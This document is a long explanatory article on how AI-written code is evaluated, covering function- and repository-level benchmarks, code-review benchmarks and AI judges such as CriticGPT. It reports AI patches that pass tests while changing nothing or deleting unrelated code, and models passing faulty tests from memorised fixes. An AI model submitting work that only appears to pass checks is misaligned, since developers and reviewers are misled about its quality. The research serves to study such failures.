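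Starliner's rehearsals had the same limit, because a simulator cannot reproduce the heat around real thrusters in space. After the first rehearsal, three thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight in 2022, though the capsule still reached the station. Several more failed in June 2024 with two astronauts on board. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

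The uncrewed flights had served as a kind of staged release, and they gave a warning. The Space Review reports that thrusters failed on both flights, and that tests before the first had already shown that thruster temperatures "could exceed qualification limits". NASA accepted the risk. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said that investigations of the earlier problems had often stopped before finding a cause. Aerospace America reported that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when NASA published its report on the crewed flight in February 2026.

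## Scoring AI-written code by function and by repository

Tests of AI-written code can cover single parts or complete programs, and the scores differ widely. HumanEval, a 2021 OpenAI benchmark of short Python functions, hardly separates strong models any more. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading models' scores on such tasks above 90%. But in *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents wrote entire programs from a description, only 22% of the best agent's programs passed all their tests.

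Joint failures could cause some of this gap, and so could accumulated error. The tasks also differ in how much the model knows about the surrounding code, how much it has to write, and what the tests check:

| Scale | What the model receives | What it writes | Which tests decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One function | Its name, inputs and description | The function | A few short tests of that function |
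| One class | The names, inputs and descriptions of its functions | All of those functions | Tests of that class |
| A function or file in a real program | A description, sometimes with related code | The missing piece | The program's tests that involve the piece |
| A repair | The program and a report of a bug | A patch | Tests of the repair, and tests that passed before it |
| A whole program | A description, sometimes with the names of files or modules | Every file | Tests that use the program from outside |

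### One function and one repair

HumanEval has 164 problems with about eight tests each. This invented problem has the same form:

```
def cheapest(prices, minimum):
    """Return the lowest price that is at least minimum,
    or None if there is no such price."""
```

The model writes the rest of the function, and a program runs it on inputs with known answers. `cheapest([80, 100, 120], 90)` should return 100, and `cheapest([90, 100], 90)` should return 90. A function that checks for "more than" instead of "at least" passes the first test and fails the second. Without the second test, the wrong function would count as correct. HumanEval lacked some tests of this kind. A later project, EvalPlus, added more thorough tests, which lowered models' scores by 19% to 29%.

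The description contains everything the model needs, and no other code uses the function, so a test like this cannot reveal a joint failure.

SWE-bench, which followed in 2023, uses real projects instead. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from a problem reported on GitHub in a Python project. The model receives the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem, and has to write a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the real fix and doesn't break the tests that passed before. The benchmark relies on those older tests alone to detect damage to anything else, so it misses damage to behaviour they don't cover.

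Fang and colleagues' benchmark includes a typical repair, from a Python library called tabulate that prints data as text tables. If a user hides a table's row labels and the label column has a name, the library still prints that name as a header, so every header sits above the wrong column. The fix is one extra condition that adds the name only if the labels are visible. The agent receives a copy of the library and the name of a failing test, and it can run commands. It has to understand code that somebody else wrote, find the right function, work out from the test what should happen, and change the code without editing the test.

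### Real classes without their surroundings

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on writing classes, which are larger than functions and smaller than repositories. The models received the names, inputs and descriptions of each class's functions and had to write the code. People had written 100 of the classes for an earlier benchmark, and the other 400 came from real projects on GitHub. The models passed 84–89% of the tests for the benchmark classes but only 25–34% of the tests for the GitHub classes.

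The number of functions can't explain this by itself. The real classes averaged 2.5 functions in one half of the sample and 3.7 in the other. A model that got each function right 90% of the time would get about 73% of three-function classes right. To get near 30%, it would have to get each function right only 67% of the time. This comparison is rough because the study counted the share of tests passed, not the share of classes that were completely right, but something made each real function much harder to write.

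One of the real classes, which works out which part of a website a visitor asked for, suggests why a model might fail. Its first function is described as returning "the domain that will be used to identify the subdomain part". The original code calls `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. The outline doesn't mention `get_domain`, so a model given only the outline can write a function that fits the description and still fails the test.

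The errors fit this explanation. The models' code for the invented classes mostly returned wrong answers, while their code for the real ones mostly crashed because it used an attribute or method that an object didn't have, or passed a value of the wrong type. However, Rahman and colleagues found a large gap between real and invented classes both among classes that depend heavily on other code and among those that don't. They conclude that dependencies are not the main cause, but they can't rule out missing context, because they withheld the rest of the project for every class.

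The tests may also have been stricter for the real classes. A tool generated them by running the original code, and some checked details such as the exact type of a value. They covered 59% of the possible paths through the real classes, compared with 93% for the invented ones. Adjusting for this made little difference to the gap.

### The same programs cut into different sizes

Yang and colleagues could test the effect of context more directly, because all their tasks came from the same 58 programs in five programming languages. They removed single functions, whole files or everything, and asked models to write what was missing. The "builds" column shows how often the resulting code compiled. The next column gives the average share of tests passed by code that compiled, and the last gives the share of all tasks in which the code passed every test.

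| Missing piece | Model and help | Builds | Tests passed | Fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function (2,324 tasks) | GPT-5.4, description only | 63.5% | 91.0% | 48.8% |
| Function | GPT-5.4 with related code | 85.4% | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| File (150) | GPT-5.4, outline and description | 70.7% | 97.4% | 55.3% |
| File | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Whole program (58) | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.8% | 88.5% | 20.7% |
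| Whole program | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 91.0% | 22.4% |

Given only a description, GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the single functions right, far below the leading scores on HumanEval. About seven in ten of its failures did not build. When a tool called RepoCoder searched the program for related code and added it to the prompt, the share of functions that did not build fell from 36.5% to 14.6%. Much of the gap between HumanEval and real programs therefore appears even when the model writes single functions, and missing context explains a large part of it.

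GPT-5.4 got 55.3% of the benchmark's files right. Every file has at least three functions, so if errors simply accumulated, a model that gets 48.8% of functions right should get at most about 12% of files right. The files did not contain exactly the same functions as the function tasks, so the researchers also compared 1,891 functions that the models had written both ways. They moved each function from the model's file into the original program and ran the same tests. GPT-5.4's success rate was 50.1% when it wrote the function alone and 55.0% when it wrote it as part of the file. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. The file gave the models information about how its functions fit together, and this outweighed the difficulty of the extra work.

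Access to the code doesn't always help. Codex, which can explore and edit a program, did much better on files than the same model without tools. Claude Code did no better than Sonnet 4.6 alone, partly because 20 of its 150 runs produced nothing to test.

### From functions to whole programs

In the table, the best score falls from 72% for single functions to about 22% for whole programs. This drop is weaker evidence of trouble in combining parts than it seems, because the whole-program score would be far below 22% if mistakes in each function were independent. The 58 programs average 40 functions long enough to test. A model that got each one right 71.7% of the time, with independent mistakes, would write a flawless program about once in 600,000 attempts.

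The agents did far better than that, for at least two reasons. They could inspect and revise a program over many steps, whereas RepoCoder only drafts a function, uses the draft to search for related code, and writes the function again. The tests also differed. A program designed by an agent will not have the same internal functions as the original, so the researchers could test only its external behaviour. We therefore can't use the fall from 72% to 22% to work out how often correct functions fail together.

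The table also shows that a high average pass rate can be misleading. The Claude Code programs that built passed an average of 91% of their tests, but only 13 of those 43 programs passed them all. Independent test failures could produce this gap. If each test has an independent 91% chance of passing, a program with 13 tests passes all of them about 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues think that most of the code handles ordinary inputs but misses boundary cases, errors and rules specific to the program. A user who relied on the 91% average would expect a nearly finished program but would usually get one that fails at least one test.

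The researchers repeated the test, giving the agents an outline of the whole program, including its files and the interfaces between them. The number of fully correct programs rose from 13 to 18 for Claude Code and from 12 to 17 for Codex, but the number that built fell from 43 to 36 for Claude Code and from 37 to 35 for Codex. The interfaces show an agent what each part must do, but knowing them also creates more ways for the parts not to fit together.

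These numbers are small, and the models may have seen the 58 programs in training because all of them are public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions from the original code and some of the tests, although the researchers had two other models check the descriptions.

### Whole programs in one answer

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, report even lower scores. Their benchmark, RAL-Bench, is based on 38 Python projects. The model receives a short description and the names of the modules the tests will use, and has to write the entire project in one answer without running any of it. The researchers then run about eleven tests of what the program does and calculate the share that pass.

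Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 43.9% of the tests, the most of 16 models, and GPT-5.2 passed 41.8%. The share of projects that worked completely was probably lower.

The researchers did not score the parts of these programs separately, so nobody can compare the results with the baseline for accumulated error. Several other causes could explain the low scores:

- **Length.** The original projects range from about 300 lines to more than 100,000. A model that must write everything in one answer has no room for the larger ones.
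- **Missing information.** On a project called Stegano, GPT-5.2 scored 17% without the names of the modules and 67% with them. The tests had been calling its program by the wrong names. Across all 38 projects, a clearer description raised the same model's score from 41.8% to 49.7%, so the finding that no model exceeded 45% applies only to the standard wording.
- **Parts that don't fit.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a version of Celery, a tool for running tasks in the background, in which one file relied on a module that the model never wrote. The tests could not start.

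In 17.2% of the failures, as in Celery's case, the program could not run or be tested at all. In the other 82.8%, the program ran but did the wrong thing, crashed or took too long. Pan and colleagues don't separate faults between modules from faults inside one module, many of which part-by-part review might have caught.

None of three simple remedies raised GPT-5.2's score: planning before writing, repairing the installation files, and fixing the code once after running tests that the model itself had generated.

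### Adding problems one at a time

Fang and colleagues control the size of a task more precisely. They build each task from one, two, three or ten problems that already have verified solutions, and call the number of problems the level. A program combines the problems, checks that none of them is already solved in the combined task, and checks that the combined solutions pass all the tests.

One task at level 2 comes from the tabulate library. The function that had the bug with the hidden labels also had a second bug. When a user set the headers to come from the first row of an empty table, the library printed headers that did not exist. The agent receives the library with both bugs and their tests, and has to make all the tests pass.

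Besides bug repair, the tasks include three kinds of work on chains of functions, where each function passes its result to the next. The model writes the contracts and hints that a verifier needs to prove a chain correct, predicts how a chain's running time grows with input size, or decides whether two chains always give the same result. The table compares the level-3 success rate with the rate expected if mistakes were independent, which is the level-1 rate cubed.

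| Task | Model | Level 1 | Level 3, predicted | Level 3, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing bugs | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Repairing bugs | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 43.5% |
| Repairing bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Completing proofs | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Completing proofs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 83.1% | 35.0% |
| Predicting running time | Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 26.0% | 48.8% |
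| Predicting running time | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% |
| Comparing programs | Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| Comparing programs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Accumulated error accounts for nearly all of the small Qwen model's decline in repairing bugs, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that repairs 200 out of 200 single bugs could have a true success rate as low as about 98.5%, but even that rate would predict 96% success on three bugs.

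Fang and colleagues attribute much of the extra loss to interference, in which repairing one bug disturbs the code around another. They count a failure on a combined task as interference if the model solved each of the task's bugs separately. By that count, interference caused 8% of Qwen's failures, 39% of Kimi's and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol's share had to be 100% because it had solved every bug separately.

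The definition also includes failures that involve no interference. The agent had 100 steps, $1.50 and 25 minutes at every level. It received no description of the bugs and didn't know how many there were, so it may have run out of time or stopped looking too early. The bugs could all be fixed together, since the developers' own repairs passed all the tests when combined. To show interference, the researchers would need to merge patches that the model wrote separately for each bug and test the result, as the STALE benchmark does.

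They also ran only the tests for the bugs in question, so a repair that broke something else in the library would still have counted as a success.

Proofs give stronger evidence that combining parts is hard, because each function's contract in a chain must guarantee what the next function needs, a requirement that a single function doesn't have. On DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of such chains, GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell to 35%, less than half of the predicted rate. Length may also have contributed, since the model had ten rounds of repair whether the chain had one function or three, and the proofs that the verifier rejected at levels 2 and 3 had used all ten. At level 10, no model completed any chain. The verifier accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs at that level, but all of them left out required parts of the specification.

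Models did better than the baseline at predicting running time, although this is the task in which the whole differs most clearly from its parts. A good sorting function takes time proportional to n·log n for n items, but if the function before it turns n items into n², sorting them takes time proportional to n²·log n. Someone who knew only each function's running time would get the chain's running time wrong, and the researchers kept only chains of this kind. However, the baseline is too strict here because it requires three correct answers in a row, while the model has to give only one, chosen from seven.

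In the program comparison at level 10, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a difference in 98.8% of cases where one link in the two chains differed. When all ten links were equivalent, it recognised this in only 45.8% of cases, down from 97.7% for a single pair, as it increasingly reported differences that did not exist. Ruling out a difference requires checking every link, whereas one suspicious link is enough to report one.

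### How far to trust the scores

The models tested on RAL-Bench date from 2025 or earlier and wrote their programs without running them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 29.8%, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 41.8%, which is slow progress for nearly three years. Agents that can run their code have improved much faster on some tasks, such as rebuilding the atlas database tool described earlier, so older scores on those tasks are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

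A rising score can also reflect faults in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers screened, and AI companies often cited their models' scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in the set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

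OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that a different correct solution can fail. As scores approach 84%, further gains may depend more on memory than on skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

The tests can also be too lenient, and to find out how often they are, somebody has to read the patches that passed.

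### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 real changes to eight open-source C projects. Each change affected a single function, and the typical bug fix was four lines long. Each model received the file and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers ran the projects' tests where they could. Two PhD students then inspected every patch independently, and agreed on all of them.

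GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, wrote 124 patches that passed the tests. On FFmpeg, a video-processing program, its patches passed all 56 test runs, but the reviewers judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct. At least 46 of the 56 that passed must therefore have been wrong. Adding up the same calculation for the seven projects that had tests shows that at least 69 (56%) of the 124 passing patches were wrong.

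Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests can pass even when a patch changes nothing. SWE-bench avoids this problem by including only fixes that came with tests.

The reviewers found 143 incorrect patches from GPT-4o in total, including those that failed the tests:

| What was wrong | Patches |
| --- | --- |
| The patch tried to do the task and failed | 76 |
| It used names that don't exist in the project | 29 |
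| It changed nothing | 15 |
| It fixed the problem in some places but not others | 14 |
| It deleted code that had nothing to do with the task | 9 |

About three quarters of these faults (105) are local, meaning that a reviewer who read the task, the old function and the new one could in principle have found them without knowing the rest of the program. The other 38 concern the patch's relation to existing code. In one, GPT-4o added support for a special character to packcc, a parser generator, but deleted the code for three other characters. In another, it used a variable called `deque->head`, although the file it had received showed that no such variable existed.

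This division reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They excluded any change that affected more than one function, which leaves little room for system-level faults. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would write better patches. But the tests are weak whichever model is used, so a newer model's mistakes in FFmpeg would pass them too.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers newer models and better tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as if they were ordinary contributions. The projects were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

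The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers sometimes disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review human-written patches and adjusted the results for the noise in their decisions. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, gives the average difference between the tests' verdicts and the maintainers' as 24 percentage points. It lists three reasons for rejection:

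- The patch did not do its main job. This is a local fault that the tests missed.
- The patch broke other code. This is a system-level fault, and the project's existing tests missed it too.
- The code was of poor quality. This can be local, as with a confusing function, or it can depend on the rest of the project, as when a patch repeats something that already exists elsewhere.

The one-half figure combines all three, so it does not measure the rate of system-level faults. Poorly written code can still work, and a maintainer who rejects it is protecting future developers rather than current users.

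The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose patch is rejected can read the comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches. METR also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' approval had risen more slowly than the benchmark scores.

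## Reviewing AI-written code one change at a time

The maintainers in METR's study judged each patch separately, and developers review most changes to shared code the same way. The author opens a pull request. The reviewer reads the diff, which lists the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them, and comments on particular lines. The author revises the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves. The reviewer can also be a language model, such as a critic model.

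*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a step before the review, in which somebody gathers information about the affected files, related issues and the reasons for the change. Researchers have almost stopped studying this step separately. The survey found 14 datasets for it from before the era of large language models, but only one since. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets test the review itself.

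### What a reviewer can see in a diff

How much background a reviewer needs depends on the fault:

| Fault | What the reviewer has to read |
| --- | --- |
| A new loop skips the last item in a list | The changed lines |
| A new line uses a variable that an earlier line in the file can leave empty | The rest of the file |
| The change renames a function that other files still call | The files that call it |
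| New code waits up to 60 seconds for an answer, but a configuration file cuts off every request after 30 | The configuration file |
| The change writes prices straight to the database, while another open pull request adds a cache | The other pull request |

An experienced reviewer may remember the 30-second limit, but nothing in the diff indicates it. Searching the code will turn up the limit and the calls to the renamed function, but searching Worker B's copy won't turn up the cache, because it isn't there yet.

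### AACR-Bench: how much context do comments need?

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much context reviewers need. The researchers took 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages and extracted 391 issues from the human reviewers' comments. Because human reviewers miss issues, the researchers also had six models review the same pull requests. Eighty engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments and added 1,114 issues from them to the list.

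The engineers then labelled each of the 1,505 issues by what a reviewer would need to see to raise it. The diff was enough for 754 (50%), another 518 (34%) needed the whole file, and 233 (15%) needed information from elsewhere in the project. These figures include only issues that people or models noticed. Faults that need wider context are harder to notice, so their true share is probably higher.

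The researchers gave five models each pull request's title and description. In some runs they added only the diff, and in others they added three pieces of related code retrieved by a search tool. In a third setup, the models worked as agents in Claude Code and looked up code themselves. The table shows results for three of the models. The middle columns give the percentage of issues found, and the last gives the percentage of the model's comments that matched a listed issue. "Retrieved code" means code found by searching for similar meaning.

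| Model and method | Diff issues | File issues | Project issues | Comments that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, diff only | 51 | 44 | 43 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieved code | 52 | 42 | 42 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, diff only | 46 | 41 | 39 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieved code | 47 | 38 | 41 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 12 | 17 | 14 | 40 |
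| Qwen3-Coder, diff only | 34 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, retrieved code | 27 | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder, agent | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

With the diff alone, these models found fewer of the issues that needed more context. GPT-5.2 still found 43% of the project issues, partly because this category includes issues that need only the pull request's title or description, which every model had. Models may also have guessed some of the others.

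Retrieved code made almost no difference. The researchers also tried a search based on shared words, and neither method changed any model's combined score for accuracy and coverage by more than about one point out of 100. The paper reports that the word search cut Claude's score by 31%, but its breakdown by type of issue implies that the rows behind that figure are labelled with the wrong models' names. With the names corrected, Claude's score barely changes. The searches probably helped so little because they look for code that resembles the change, and the code that conflicts with it may look quite different. For example, a line in a configuration file that sets a 30-second limit has little in common with a function that waits for an answer.

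As agents, the models could look anywhere in the project, and four of the five did slightly better on project issues than on diff issues. But they still found far fewer project issues than they found from the diff alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents get absorbed in outside dependencies and overlook obvious local problems. The agents also commented much less. Claude wrote about one comment for every eleven patches as an agent and nearly two per patch without context. Its comments as an agent were over four times as likely to match a known issue, so a busy developer might well prefer them. Comparing the two at equal numbers of comments would show whether looking up code helped Claude find more issues.

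The answer key can make scores too high or too low. All five models were among the six that helped write it, so a model gets credit for issues it raised itself. But a comment about a real problem that isn't in the key counts as a false alarm.

### Choosing better context

In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) chose the extra code more carefully. In one example, a developer adds a function that deletes a cloud build through an old version of an interface, while another file in the same pull request creates builds through the new version. The human reviewer asked whether the deletion should use the new version too. DeepSeek-V3, given only the changed lines, suggested checking that the build exists before deleting it. When it also received the creation code, it listed the version mismatch as its second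 concern.

The researchers tested this model on 1,438 small changes to programs in the language Go. A second model edited the code based on its comments, and the researchers counted a success if any comment led to code that exactly matched the human author's final revision. The human reviewers' own comments succeeded only 36.1% of the time, which is a practical upper limit.

| What DeepSeek-V3 did | Success rate |
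| --- | --- |
| Gave its single most important comment, from the diff alone | 17.2% |
| Listed every issue, from the diff alone | 21.8% |
| Listed every issue, with the surrounding function and similar code from the same commit | 25.6% |
| Combined the lists made with and without that context | 28.0% |

Context helped, but less than asking for a full list did. Adding the definitions and uses of the changed names did not improve on the best combination, which is surprising because a broken interface would show up there. Human reviewers may seldom have commented on such problems, and the test counts only changes they asked for.

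A list counts as a success if it contains one good comment, so this score does not penalise false alarms. The combined lists averaged 7.2 comments per change. The researchers could cut them to about three with almost no loss by dropping comments that led to no edit or to the same edit as another comment.

### MCR-Bench: several rounds of review

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 tasks taken from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. In each round, the model receives the current diff, the linked issues and the discussion so far. It must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

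Seven models from 2025 found between 34% and 63% of the defects, and between 38% and 54% of their reports were false alarms. GPT-5.2 found 56%, with 38% false alarms. These figures are much better than those from AACR-Bench, but the task is easier because the discussion may already name a defect that is still open, and a model can get credit for repeating it. Two purpose-built review tools generally did worse than the same models with a direct prompt.

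About two thirds of the defects concern documentation, layout, code structure or missing tests rather than how the program behaves. Only 5% involve interfaces between components. On average, the models found 45% of the interface defects and 56% of the missing checks for errors and unexpected values.

Four programmers also sorted the models' mistakes by cause. They attributed 23% of the missed defects to effects that crossed files or appeared further downstream, and 25% to models forgetting a defect from an earlier round. The most common false alarm (33%) was reporting a defect the author had already fixed.

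To build MCR-Bench, Zheng and colleagues kept only merged pull requests and removed any that a later analysis linked to new bugs. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes many cases in which human reviewers approved a change that later caused bugs. MCR-Bench therefore measures how well a model finds the defects that human reviewers found, but provides little evidence of how well it finds those they missed.

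### Cross-file bugs and joint failures

Neither AACR-Bench nor MCR-Bench separates joint failures from ordinary bugs that cross files. If a patch renames a function without updating an existing caller, the patch itself is wrong. If another developer adds the caller in a separate pull request, as in the Django example, the result is a joint failure. Both benchmarks would put these two faults in the same category, though the second may not appear in them at all, because each review covers one pull request and the fault needs two open ones.

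Researchers could fill this gap by finding interfering pairs of patches as the STALE benchmark does, then giving reviewers one patch, both patches or the merged program. The difference in detection rates would show how much less often part-by-part review finds the faults.

### When the number of changes doubles

Reviewers also have less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

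| Share of pull requests | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company coped with the review queue mainly by giving fewer changes a full human review.

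In other projects, though, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with detected AI use were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. A study by He and colleagues found no such gap when it compared changes by the same author in the same month.

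### Can a stable revert rate reveal joint failures?

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly at the company. The researchers also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following two weeks. These developers opened more bug fixes, but also more new features, by almost the same margin. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss many defects and incidents.

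The measures are especially poor at detecting joint failures. A revert removes one change, but the team behind the price service would want to keep both the cache and the bulk update, so somebody would open a new pull request that makes `bulk_update` clear the cache. The revert rate would not change. The bug-fix check counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it would miss Worker A's fix for a problem that appeared when Worker B's change merged.

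The problem gets worse as the number of changes grows. When the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, the possible pairs of changes grew almost tenfold. Most pairs are unrelated, but if joint failures rose in proportion, from two a month to 19, and developers fixed each one with a new pull request instead of a revert, the revert rate would not rise.

Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of those fixes may have repaired failures caused by combining individually correct changes, but the researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones.

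### Reviewers that can run the program

An AI reviewer can make checks that human reviewers rarely have time for, such as searching the whole project for every use of a function, reading the configuration files, building the program and writing a test for anything that looks suspicious. In the atlas task described earlier, an agent that compared its program with the original did far better than one that didn't, and doing the same could help a reviewer.

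The benchmarks above don't show how much running the code helps, because they all score written comments. Khan and colleagues say future benchmarks should cover running the code, for example to see whether it builds and passes its tests, and impact analysis, which means working out what else a change will affect. The models that did poorly as agents on AACR-Bench date from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

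In the price service, an agent's chance of finding the fault would depend on whether A's cache was merged before the agent reviewed B's patch. If the cache is already in the mainline, the agent could search for everything that touches the database, find the cache, and run a lookup before and after a bulk update. If A's pull request is still open, B's code will return the right price every time the agent runs it. A merge queue would later rerun the tests on the combined code, but developers don't normally repeat the review.

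## What AI judges miss when they see one part or see everything

Repeating the review on merged code would show one reviewer both the cache and the bulk update, along with the rest of the program. With that much to read, the reviewer may overlook a fault that would be obvious in a single patch. Researchers have begun to measure this effect in AI judges, which are language models that score work or decide whether to accept it. They plant a known fault and vary how much of the work the judge sees.

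### CriticGPT and short pieces of code

CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI based on GPT-4, reviewed short answers one at a time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it mostly on bugs that people had planted:

1. ChatGPT wrote code in answer to a request.
2. A contractor added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in code review.
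3. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.
4. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained the model to write critiques that would rank highly.

Contractors knew what a good critique should mention because of the planted bug. On unaltered code, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

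When the code contained errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred models' critiques to people's in 63% of cases. The human critics typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. But the models also raised more imaginary and trivial problems than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also raised more of these false alarms. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but raised fewer false alarms.

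In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The function checked that the file's path started with `/safedir`, so files in a different directory called `/safedir_old` would also pass. A reviewer needs only the request and the function to see the mistake. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their code snippets were short, that the critic could not handle several files, and that they had not investigated bugs spread over many lines. Their results therefore provide little evidence about joint failures.

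OpenAI has since built a reviewer for whole repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. When GPT-5 had access to the whole repository and could run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. The agents in AACR-Bench found fewer issues than models that saw only the diff, but that benchmark counted all kinds of comment, while OpenAI's reviewers were looking for serious bugs. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

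The team accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would trust its comments. A comment is worth making only if the expected saving outweighs the expected time spent checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer could warn that Worker B's patch would fail if somebody else were adding a cache. If such a warning is right one time in 50 and then saves ten hours, it saves 12 minutes on average, which doesn't justify 15 minutes of checking. A reviewer tuned this way would not report most joint failures that it could only guess at.

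Other researchers have studied long documents. The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers of scientific papers find errors such as internal inconsistencies, and whether they raise false alarms on clean papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an automated method for planting contradictions in manuscripts. A contradiction can resemble a joint failure, since each of the two statements may look fine alone. But to learn whether a judge should see a page or a whole paper, researchers have to show it the same fault both ways.

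### REFLECT: one step or the whole run

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Time to REFLECT* for research agents, which search for information, use tools and write a long report. They took records of agents' work and had a language model rewrite only one step, or one passage of the final report, to introduce a particular kind of fault. Two annotators checked that the edited version had the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit caused no other major problem. This produced 472 pairs of original and edited records, of which 140 had a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the report.

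A judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the success rates of two judges. With a rubric, the judge scored several criteria and the researchers averaged the scores, while without one it gave a single overall score.

| Judge | What it judged | Rubric | Saw the whole | Saw single steps or passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
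| GPT-5.4 | Agent's steps | Yes | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent's steps | No | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Final report | Yes | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Final report | No | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent's steps | Yes | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent's steps | No | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Final report | Yes | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Final report | No | 12.5% | 23.2% |

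The narrow view did better in every row, but neither view was reliable. Picking a version at random would be right half the time, so a success rate of 24% suggests that the judge often gave both versions the same score, which counted as a miss. Ties happen easily when one score covers a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps that each deserve 8 out of 10, and the edit reduces one of them to 4. The average falls only to 7.8, so a judge that gives whole numbers will probably answer 8 both times. If it scores the edited step alone, the difference is four points. Wang, He and colleagues likewise suggest that errors get diluted when a judge scores everything together.

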